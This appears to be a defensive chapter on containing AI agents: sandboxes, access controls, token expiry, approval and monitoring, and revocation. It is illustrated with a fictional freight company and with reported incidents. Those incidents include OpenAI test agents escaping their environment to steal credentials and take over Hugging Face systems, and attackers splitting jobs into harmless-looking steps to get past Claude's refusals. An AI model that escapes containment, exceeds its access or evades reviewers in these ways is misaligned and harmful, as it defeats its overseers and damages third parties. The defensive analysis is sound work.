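Suppose a sandbox has two layers, and each alone would fail 10% of the time. If no single route passes through both, the agent escapes 1% of the time. If there is a 5% chance of such a route, for example a flawed service that both layers allow, the agent escapes about 6% of the time. Adding a third layer that stops nine out of ten agents would lower this only to about 5.1% if that layer also allowed traffic to the service. OpenAI therefore gains more from removing the service than from adding another firewall with the same exception.

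OpenAI is also building a way to halt tests across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. That is much faster than the response on 19 July, but a group of agents working at the average rate on the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack would still take about 330 actions in that hour. OpenAI says it is working on software to end tests automatically if nobody answers a serious alert.

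### Programs that open strangers' files

Hugging Face also had a containment problem. Its workers contained no AI model, but they opened datasets that anyone could upload, which made them similar to agents that run untrusted code.

Early in the attack, a worker exposed settings that included secrets and tokens, according to the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier quotes. A stronger boundary around the worker wouldn't have helped at this point, because the secrets were already inside it.

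The agents later took over the machines the workers ran on. IMDA, Singapore's communications and media regulator, explains in an advisory that this kind of control includes any cloud and cluster credentials on the machine.

A list of approved sites would have done little to limit this attack, because the agents sent orders to the workers through a site the workers already needed. Afterward, Hugging Face added stricter rules about which programs its clusters will start.

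Suppose Tarnside's customers upload customs forms, and a program on the booking server extracts the text. An intruder who takes over this program with a malicious form gains control of the booking server and gets its stored database login. If the server also holds the token that allows changes to the code repository, the intruder can reach eight of the ten nodes in Tarnside's graph.

Tarnside could instead run the program in a small virtual machine with no credentials and no network connection. The booking server would pass in one form, take back the text, and then delete the virtual machine. An intruder who took over the virtual machine could read that form and return false text, so the booking server would still have to check the text. But the intruder couldn't use the machine to log in to anything, and the next customer's form would go to a fresh one. This takes some processing time and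 requires redesigning the upload system, which may be why many companies don't do it.

### The container at Modal

The agents' base at Modal was a container where a customer's application let anyone on the internet compile and run code without logging in. An agent used the application to gain full control inside that container.

Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* states that the company's platform and isolation held. OpenAI agrees, and the attack didn't affect any other customer's work. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the fault was in the customer's code.

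Modal's isolation protected other customers and the underlying machines, as designed. It wasn't meant to protect the rest of the internet from code inside the container. Without needing to escape, the agents used the container to contact other companies' services with stolen credentials, relay their traffic and publish results for other agents to collect.

Modal says such public access is never the default. It recommends that customers require a login, limit which addresses can connect, restrict outbound traffic to what the application needs, and treat anything users submit as untrusted. A login would probably have kept the agents out unless they found a credential, and a strict limit on outbound traffic would have made the container nearly useless as a base. Hugging Face would have had more reason to set that limit than the customer did, because most of the harm happened outside the customer's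 container.

### Sandboxes in coding agents

Companies like Tarnside often need a sandbox because coding agents run code on their developers' machines all day. Claude Code could originally read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests accumulated.

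Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets commands run without asking the user, as long as they write only to the project folder and contact only approved sites. This cut permission requests by 84%. By default, however, commands in the sandbox can still read most files on the computer.

The sandbox also covers only part of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, it restricts the commands Claude runs, but the built-in file-editing tools and any local MCP servers still run directly on the computer. Anthropic therefore considers it insufficient for unsupervised work and recommends running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a broader process sandbox. Users have to switch the command sandbox on. If it can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, though an administrator can change this.

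When Codex runs on a user's computer, its default sandbox lets it write only to the active workspace and blocks network access. Turning on the network alone gives commands unrestricted outbound access. A list of approved sites takes effect only if the user also enables a separate feature. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a company-wide policy for its own staff that allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

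When Codex needs to do something outside its sandbox, it can ask the user for approval or, with a different setting, ask a second AI model. The second model reviews only actions that need approval, not what Codex does inside the sandbox, so a sandbox that allows too much also means fewer actions are reviewed.

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine because Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge whether a command is safe. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and the user chooses which folders to share and whether Claude may change or delete the files in them. Companies testing the product found that their security software couldn't monitor anything inside the virtual machine. Anthropic offers activity logs that administrators can retrieve later, but reviewing them afterward can't stop an agent from sending out files.

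### Unknown flaws and growing exceptions

OpenAI's package service had several flaws that nobody knew about until agents found them. Companies can use their own agents to look for such flaws first, as OpenAI has begun to do, but they can't prove that none remain. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. It also reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

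A company can also try to make its agents less inclined to escape. After the attack, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and scaffold it uses in Codex. In preliminary experiments, models broke into systems outside the test at less than 1% of the earlier rate. But if about 700 agents took part in the original attack, the same reduction could still leave as many as seven, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to help hundreds of others. This measure also works only for an organisation's own agents, because attackers can choose different instructions.

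Exceptions weaken a sandbox more gradually. When a Claude Code user approves a new site, the approval can apply to all later sessions. Some tools don't work in the sandbox, so users exempt them. The lists of writable folders from the company, the project and the user are combined, so a user can add to what the company allowed. An agent that can write to the program's settings files may be able to add something that runs outside the sandbox the next time the program starts.

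Anthropic made exceptions in Cowork. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork didn't work at all if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some of them need programs on the user's computer. Code that Claude writes still runs inside, and Anthropic reasonably judges that moving the loop made little difference to security. But local MCP servers now have whatever access the computer gives them, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

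Even a perfect sandbox at Tarnside would not restrict an agent running on an attacker's own machine. But attackers also have reasons to sandbox their own agents. An ordinary file restriction could have kept the Zhuhai hacker's agent from exposing its operator's keys.

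## What access controls can limit

Access controls restrict what a credential allows its holder to do. Unlike a sandbox, they work wherever the agent runs, so a defender can use them to limit both its own agents and an attacker's.

### Removing arrows from the graph

Tarnside Freight's graph has ten nodes. Once the booking server holds a token that can change the code repository, an intruder with the clerk's account can reach all ten. An outsider who hijacks a coding agent starts at the repository and can reach eight of them. Tarnside can lower both numbers by adding controls one at a time.

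Under least privilege, Tarnside replaces the token with a read-only one. The booking server can still download its updates, but the clerk's route now ends at the customer database, after four nodes. The software-writing agent can still reach eight nodes, because its job is to change the code.

Next, Tarnside gives each workload (a program or job that runs by itself) a separate credential. Until now the build system has used one login that opens the whole secrets manager. Its new key can only install booking software on the booking server. A less dangerous arrow from the build system to the booking server replaces the one to the secrets manager. An intruder who starts in the repository can now reach only the build system, the booking server and the customer database.

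Network segmentation means dividing a network into parts and blocking the connections between them that nobody needs. Tarnside lets administrators sign in to the booking server only from their own part of the network. The password in the old script still works, but the clerk's computer can't connect to the server.

Strong authentication can prevent an intruder from gaining a foothold in the first place. If the clerk signs in with a physical security key that responds only to the genuine website, a caller can't talk the clerk into approving the intruder's sign-in. CISA urges organisations to use phishing-resistant sign-ins like this. Malware on the clerk's computer could still use a session the clerk has already opened.

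Finally, Tarnside requires a second person to approve any code change before the build system runs it. Programmers call this kind of rule branch protection.

| Control added to those above | Nodes reachable from the clerk's account | Nodes reachable from the code repository |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 |
| Read-only token on the booking server | 4 | 8 |
| Separate key for the build system | 4 | 4 |
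| Booking server logins only from the administrators' network | 2 | 4 |
| Security key for the clerk | 2, but the phone call fails | 4 |
| Second person approves code before it runs | 2 | 1 |

The order in which controls are applied affects how much each one seems to achieve. Segmentation alone would have cut the clerk's ten nodes to two, but would have left the software-writing agent with eight.

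None of these controls changes what an outsider can reach by hijacking the delivery agent, which needs the customer database for its work. Tarnside can narrow the agent's access instead of removing it. If the database holds 200,000 orders and the agent can open only those of the customer it is talking to, a hijacked conversation might expose a dozen orders. The software in front of the database has to enforce this limit, because a hijacker may persuade the model to ignore an instruction in its prompt.

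The graph also changes over time. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear when several seemingly unrelated changes combine, as when Tarnside's developer put the powerful token on a server whose password was already in a script. Marcus Hutchins, in his MalwareTech essay, recommends giving testers an ordinary workstation or an employee's login and seeing whether they can reach what a real attacker would want. Such a test can find arrows missing from the company's own graph.

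### How the controls performed in real intrusions

In the ten-hour intrusion that Unit 42 investigated, branch protection stopped the attacker's backdoors but didn't prevent the attacker from using the build system to extract cloud keys. Cruz and colleagues recommend requiring several people to review all files that define cloud systems, with protection that nobody can switch off.

A second person also has to review a code change before the automatic build runs. At Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent made a draft change, and an automatic build ran the agent's code although nobody had accepted the change. If Tarnside's build system tests drafts with its usual credentials, an agent's code could run with those credentials before the second person approves it.

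Narrow permissions stopped another agent in the same attack. It had taken over a Hugging Face worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine the worker ran on. According to OpenAI, these let the agent read information about that machine and the worker, but Hugging Face's system denied the agent's requests to list more of the cluster or read the stored secrets.

Another agent got further with a different credential. It used a worker's token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret, it listed about 54 destinations and gained administrator-level read access to a cluster. Limiting what one credential can do therefore helps only as far as the other credentials on the same machine are limited too.

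The credential that many workloads shared for OpenAI's package service did more harm. On 26 June, agents gained their administrator rights by combining it with a flaw in how the service renewed tokens. Separate credentials wouldn't have fixed the flaw, but they would have made it easier to identify the test run responsible and cut off only that run.

Sharing a credential also increases the harm from an ordinary leak. Suppose 200 workloads each have a 0.1% chance of leaking their credential in a given month. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, whether or not they share. But a leak exposes everything that all 200 workloads can do if they share a credential, and only one workload's access if they don't.

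Segmentation had mixed results at Hugging Face. The dataset server accepted only approved web addresses, which blocked the agents' early attempts to get cloud credentials from an internal service, according to the security company Elastic. The agents then switched to reading files on the worker. Network restrictions also protected Hugging Face's code repositories, but they let in anyone with the right VPN key, and the agents used the stolen one.

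Other controls make credentials harder to collect. MalwareTech recommends Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in a protected area outside the main operating system. It also recommends LAPS, which gives every computer a different local administrator password, so an intruder who steals one can't use it on the next computer.

### Token lifetimes

Companies can also make credentials expire. If a token is valid for a period L and a thief needs a time D between stealing it and using it, the token is useless to the thief whenever D is longer than L. If D is shorter, the result depends on how old the token was. For a theft at a random moment in the token's life, the chance that it still works is:

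P = 1 − D/L

In the Marimo notebook intrusion, the attacker first used a stolen cloud key 48 minutes after the notebook session ended. If the key had been a one-hour token and the attacker had taken it just before the session ended, it would have had a 20% chance of still working. If the attacker had taken it when the credential theft began, 62 minutes before the first use, it would certainly have expired.

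The same attacker was much faster after the gap. It requested the next credential, a key for remote logins, 21 seconds after first using the cloud key. An attacker who always worked at that speed would gain far more from stolen tokens:

| Token lifetime | Still valid after 48 minutes | Still valid after 21 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 20% | 99% |
| 12 hours | 93% | Over 99.9% |
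| No expiry | 100% | 100% |

Tarnside could bring the faster attacker's chance back down to 20% only if its tokens expired after about 26 seconds. Every program would then have to renew its token more than 3,300 times a day, and a brief fault in the login service would stop all of them. Short lifetimes are still useful because they make old tokens in scripts, logs and public datasets worthless. They protect much less against an agent that uses a token as soon as it finds one.

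Short-lived tokens also don't help much while the intruder controls the machine that receives them, because the intruder can take the next one. And a short-lived token may give access to a permanent credential. If Tarnside's cloud tokens last 15 minutes but the login keys in its secrets manager never expire, an intruder needs the cloud token only long enough to copy a login key.

Some services tie a token to a second key that stays on one device, so a copied token fails on any other machine. Where a company can't do this, it can monitor which addresses its tokens are used from. Elastic, for example, offers an alert for a cloud token used from several addresses. The Marimo attacker's 12 requests from 11 addresses fit that pattern. Legitimate programs sometimes change address too, so the alert needs tuning.

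A long-lived access token does less harm if it permits very little. On 9 July, without logging in, agents got OpenAI's package service to issue access tokens that lasted a year. According to OpenAI, their later attempts to use this access to gain administrator rights failed. They needed the stolen signing key to get those rights.

### Access for an organisation's own agents

Giving each agent its own identity avoids three problems with sharing an employee's account. If Tarnside's delivery agent used the account of the employee who installed it, which would be the quickest way to set it up, the agent could open everything the employee can. The logs wouldn't show which of them had done what, and Tarnside couldn't shut out the agent without shutting out the employee.

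NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* was published in 2020, before language-model agents were in common use. It advises granting access for one session at a time, with only the privileges the task needs, and not trusting a request just because it comes from inside the network. The joint guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and their partners advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and not to give agents broad or unrestricted access. The procurement agent in its example was dangerous because one set of permissions covered finance, email and contracts.

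Tarnside could divide permissions by action as well as by system. The delivery agent could be allowed to look up an order but not change its destination, and the software-writing agent to propose a code change but not approve it. These limits work whether an outsider has hijacked the agent or the agent has exceeded its task by itself, because the booking system can refuse a forbidden request regardless of what caused it.

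Companies can also limit agents to a list of approved tools. Cruz and colleagues advise companies to keep an inventory of every model connection, API key, MCP gateway and AI tool, and to give each one strict rate limits, minimal permissions and detailed logs. A rate limit can greatly slow bulk theft. If Tarnside allowed its delivery agent 60 order lookups an hour, an outsider who hijacked it would need 139 days to copy all 200,000 orders.

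Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol need their own authorisation. For servers that agents contact over the web, the protocol has optional rules based on OAuth. These rules require a server to check that a token was issued for that server, and forbid it from passing the token on to another service. A token for Tarnside's order server would therefore not work on its payroll server. Servers that run on the user's own computer usually take their credentials from that computer, so the administrator has to limit those credentials separately.

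This authorisation shows only that an agent may use a server. A hijacked delivery agent still has a valid token, and the order server can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the agent's request for an order.

#### Human approval

The organisation can require a person to approve actions with serious consequences. If the delivery agent handles 400 requests a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, an employee spends three hours and 20 minutes a day approving requests, and customers wait whenever that employee is busy. If only changes of destination for valuable cargo need approval, and there are ten a day, the work takes five minutes.

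A less visible problem is that people may check less carefully as approval requests accumulate, as Claude Code's users did. Suppose a Tarnside employee would catch 90% of harmful changes when checking ten requests a day, but only 30% when checking 400. Requiring approval for everything would then let through seven times as many harmful changes.

The employee also needs to see the actual destination and what is being sent, taken from the tool call, because the agent's summary may be wrong. If the agent has been hijacked, the errors may favour the attacker. Attackers can also get a harmful job approved by splitting it into steps that look harmless, which is how they got past Claude's refusals in the 2025 espionage campaign.

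A second AI model can do some of the checking without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the reviewer from its Codex product on records from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI already knew about these attacks, and the experiments don't show how many harmless actions the reviewer would have held up in everyday use.

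Users who tire of approvals may turn them off. Elastic has an alert for AI coding tools started with permission checks bypassed. It also advises companies to keep credential-theft alerts on for approved agents, instead of trusting everything those agents do.

### The Binance theft

In the October 2026 theft from Binance, one of the company's own AI tools provided a path between employees' computers. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it.

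The intruders used the tool, together with the computer of the engineer who had taken their fake coding test, to take over two colleagues' machines. According to *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026), one of the two machines belonged to the engineer infected in June and held a token with permission to deploy containers. On 29 October the intruders used this engineer's credentials to sign in to the other engineer's computer, deployed a container, and ran the script that attacked the transfer-signing service.

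Binance's published findings don't make clear what role the AI tool played. If the tool could run programs on colleagues' computers, Binance needed to restrict that ability. If it only helped the intruders find information or credentials, the more important mistake was storing that material on those computers.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. He said the other steps, including the use of an over-broad deployment permission, didn't require a model. That fits the published account, since a person could have used the deployment token just as well as an agent. A token with narrower permissions would have hindered either.

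A short token lifetime would probably have made little difference. The intruders took over the engineers' computers nine days before they carried out the theft, but they still had access and could probably have collected newer tokens. Requiring a second person to approve any new container with access to the signing service would have been a better obstacle.

Binance had protected the secret keys to its wallets. The day after the theft, its *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that any had leaked. The signing service could use the keys on the intruders' behalf, so they didn't need to steal them. According to Markovic, the intruders used a feature of the Ethereum blockchain that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program, and gave their own program partial control over a Binance wallet.

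Removing the intruders from Binance's computers wouldn't by itself have cancelled those powers, which may help explain the slow response described in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). Binance said it lost valuable time because it had to work out special procedures for revoking access and authorisations during the attack.

About 94% of the $6.34 billion loss came after the first transfers, which took almost $400 million and alerted Binance. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after the company began investigating. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the withdrawals went on for nearly four hours, which works out to about $26 million a minute on average. Binance and its partners later froze about $2.85 billion, and Binance promised to cover users' losses.

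Greig reports that Binance has since replaced the compromised devices and credentials, tightened its controls on devices and wallets, and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. Three outside firms are reviewing its security, according to *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026).

Segal recommends running strangers' code only in a disposable virtual machine, never on a work computer. This would probably have contained the coding test. It would have been less likely to prevent the infection in June, because the engineer thought the tampered program was a normal work tool. Segal also points out that employees who report a suspected fake interview have to admit to looking for another job, so he suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports. He has no evidence that fear of punishment caused a delay at Binance,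 but the suggestion is easy to adopt and could help other companies revoke access sooner.

### Automatic revocation

The Binance case shows the value of being ready to revoke access when an attack begins. If software can revoke access without waiting for a person, the decision takes almost no time, and the defender is more likely to act before the intruder first moves to another machine.

Hutchins, writing at MalwareTech, describes a common mistake at many companies. Security teams wipe the computer that triggered the alert but leave its stolen credentials active, because changing them might disrupt the people or programs that use them. By then the intruder may be on another machine and can use the same credentials to get back in. Hutchins therefore wants companies to be able to replace every credential automatically on command.

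Defenders need a wider response when an attacker has several ways back in. In the ten-hour intrusion, the agents had set up access through remote login keys, cloud identities, build systems, small cloud programs and the rules for restarting containers. Cruz and colleagues advise revoking credentials, ending OAuth sessions, freezing the build system and isolating cloud accounts at the same time. If a team instead closed five routes one after another, taking ten minutes over each, the last route would stay open for 50 minutes, and the intruder could use it to reopen the others.

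But automatic revocation also causes harm when the alarm is false. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm that revocation would prevent, and F the cost of revoking access by mistake. Automatic revocation is worthwhile on average if:

p × H > (1 − p) × F

Suppose an intrusion would cost Tarnside $500,000, and one alert in 1,000 is real. If every alert automatically locks the clerk's account for an hour, at a cost of $50, the 999 false alarms cost about $50,000, a tenth of the loss the lockouts help prevent. Locking the booking server's credentials stops deliveries and costs $20,000 each time, so the same policy would cost almost $20 million. It would save money there only if more than about 3.8% of alerts were real.

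Hutchins's advice to lock accounts automatically is persuasive for alerts that are rarely false, because a company can undo a lockout but not a ransom attack. For less reliable alerts, a company can use milder measures. For example, Tarnside could limit the booking server's credential to reading one order at a time, and leave its other access unchanged until someone investigates.

Attackers could also trigger automatic defenses on purpose. An agent that enters wrong passwords for every employee might lock out the whole company, including the administrators trying to stop it. Companies need emergency accounts that automatic rules can't lock, and those accounts need especially strong protection.

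For a company like Binance, the possible loss is so large that even a doubtful alert can justify pausing withdrawals. At the average rate of the October theft, a ten-minute pause would have saved about $260 million. A false alarm would have annoyed customers and perhaps frightened the market, but the delayed transfers could have gone through afterwards.

### What model providers can limit

A company that serves a model can cut off attackers even when their victims can't identify them. The most direct way is to ban their accounts, but the company has to notice them first. Anthropic took ten days to investigate the 2025 espionage campaign and ban the accounts it identified. In that time, an attacker who needed ten hours per intrusion could in theory complete 24 in a row. Automatic filters can act sooner, but they check each request without information about the rest of the operation.

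Bans are also awkward when the attacker uses someone else's account, as in the ten-hour intrusion. The victim was better placed than the provider to see that something was wrong, and Cruz and colleagues advise companies to look for accounts that suddenly start using AI models.

A provider can also refuse dangerous requests or reserve its most capable version for approved users, as OpenAI does with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reports that the filters on its public products would have flagged the agents' high-risk output in ExploitGym. But such filters can block defenders too, as they did when Hugging Face tried to analyse its attack logs.

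A provider can go further with a model that it keeps to itself and withdraw it completely. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down work with the research model's family by 23 July and locked away the models' weights, the files of numbers that a computer needs to run them. OpenAI needed more than a week to find every version, even inside its own company, and it found and shut down one more on 29 July.

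Nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are public, because people who have downloaded it can keep running it. Downloadable models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so restricted release mainly gives defenders time. Its value depends on how many flaws they repair and how many stored passwords they remove before a comparable model is available to everyone.

Users can switch off the filters on a downloadable model, so its developers have to act before release. They can remove attack code and hacking instructions from the training data. This should make some attacks harder, especially those that require the model to write new attack code. But a user can train the model further on the missing material, and an agent with internet access can look much of it up, as the Zhuhai hacker's agent did.

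Much lateral movement also doesn't depend on attack material. An agent needs to understand scripts, servers and logins to find a password in Tarnside's old script and try it on the booking server. A model without that knowledge would be of little use to Tarnside's developers.
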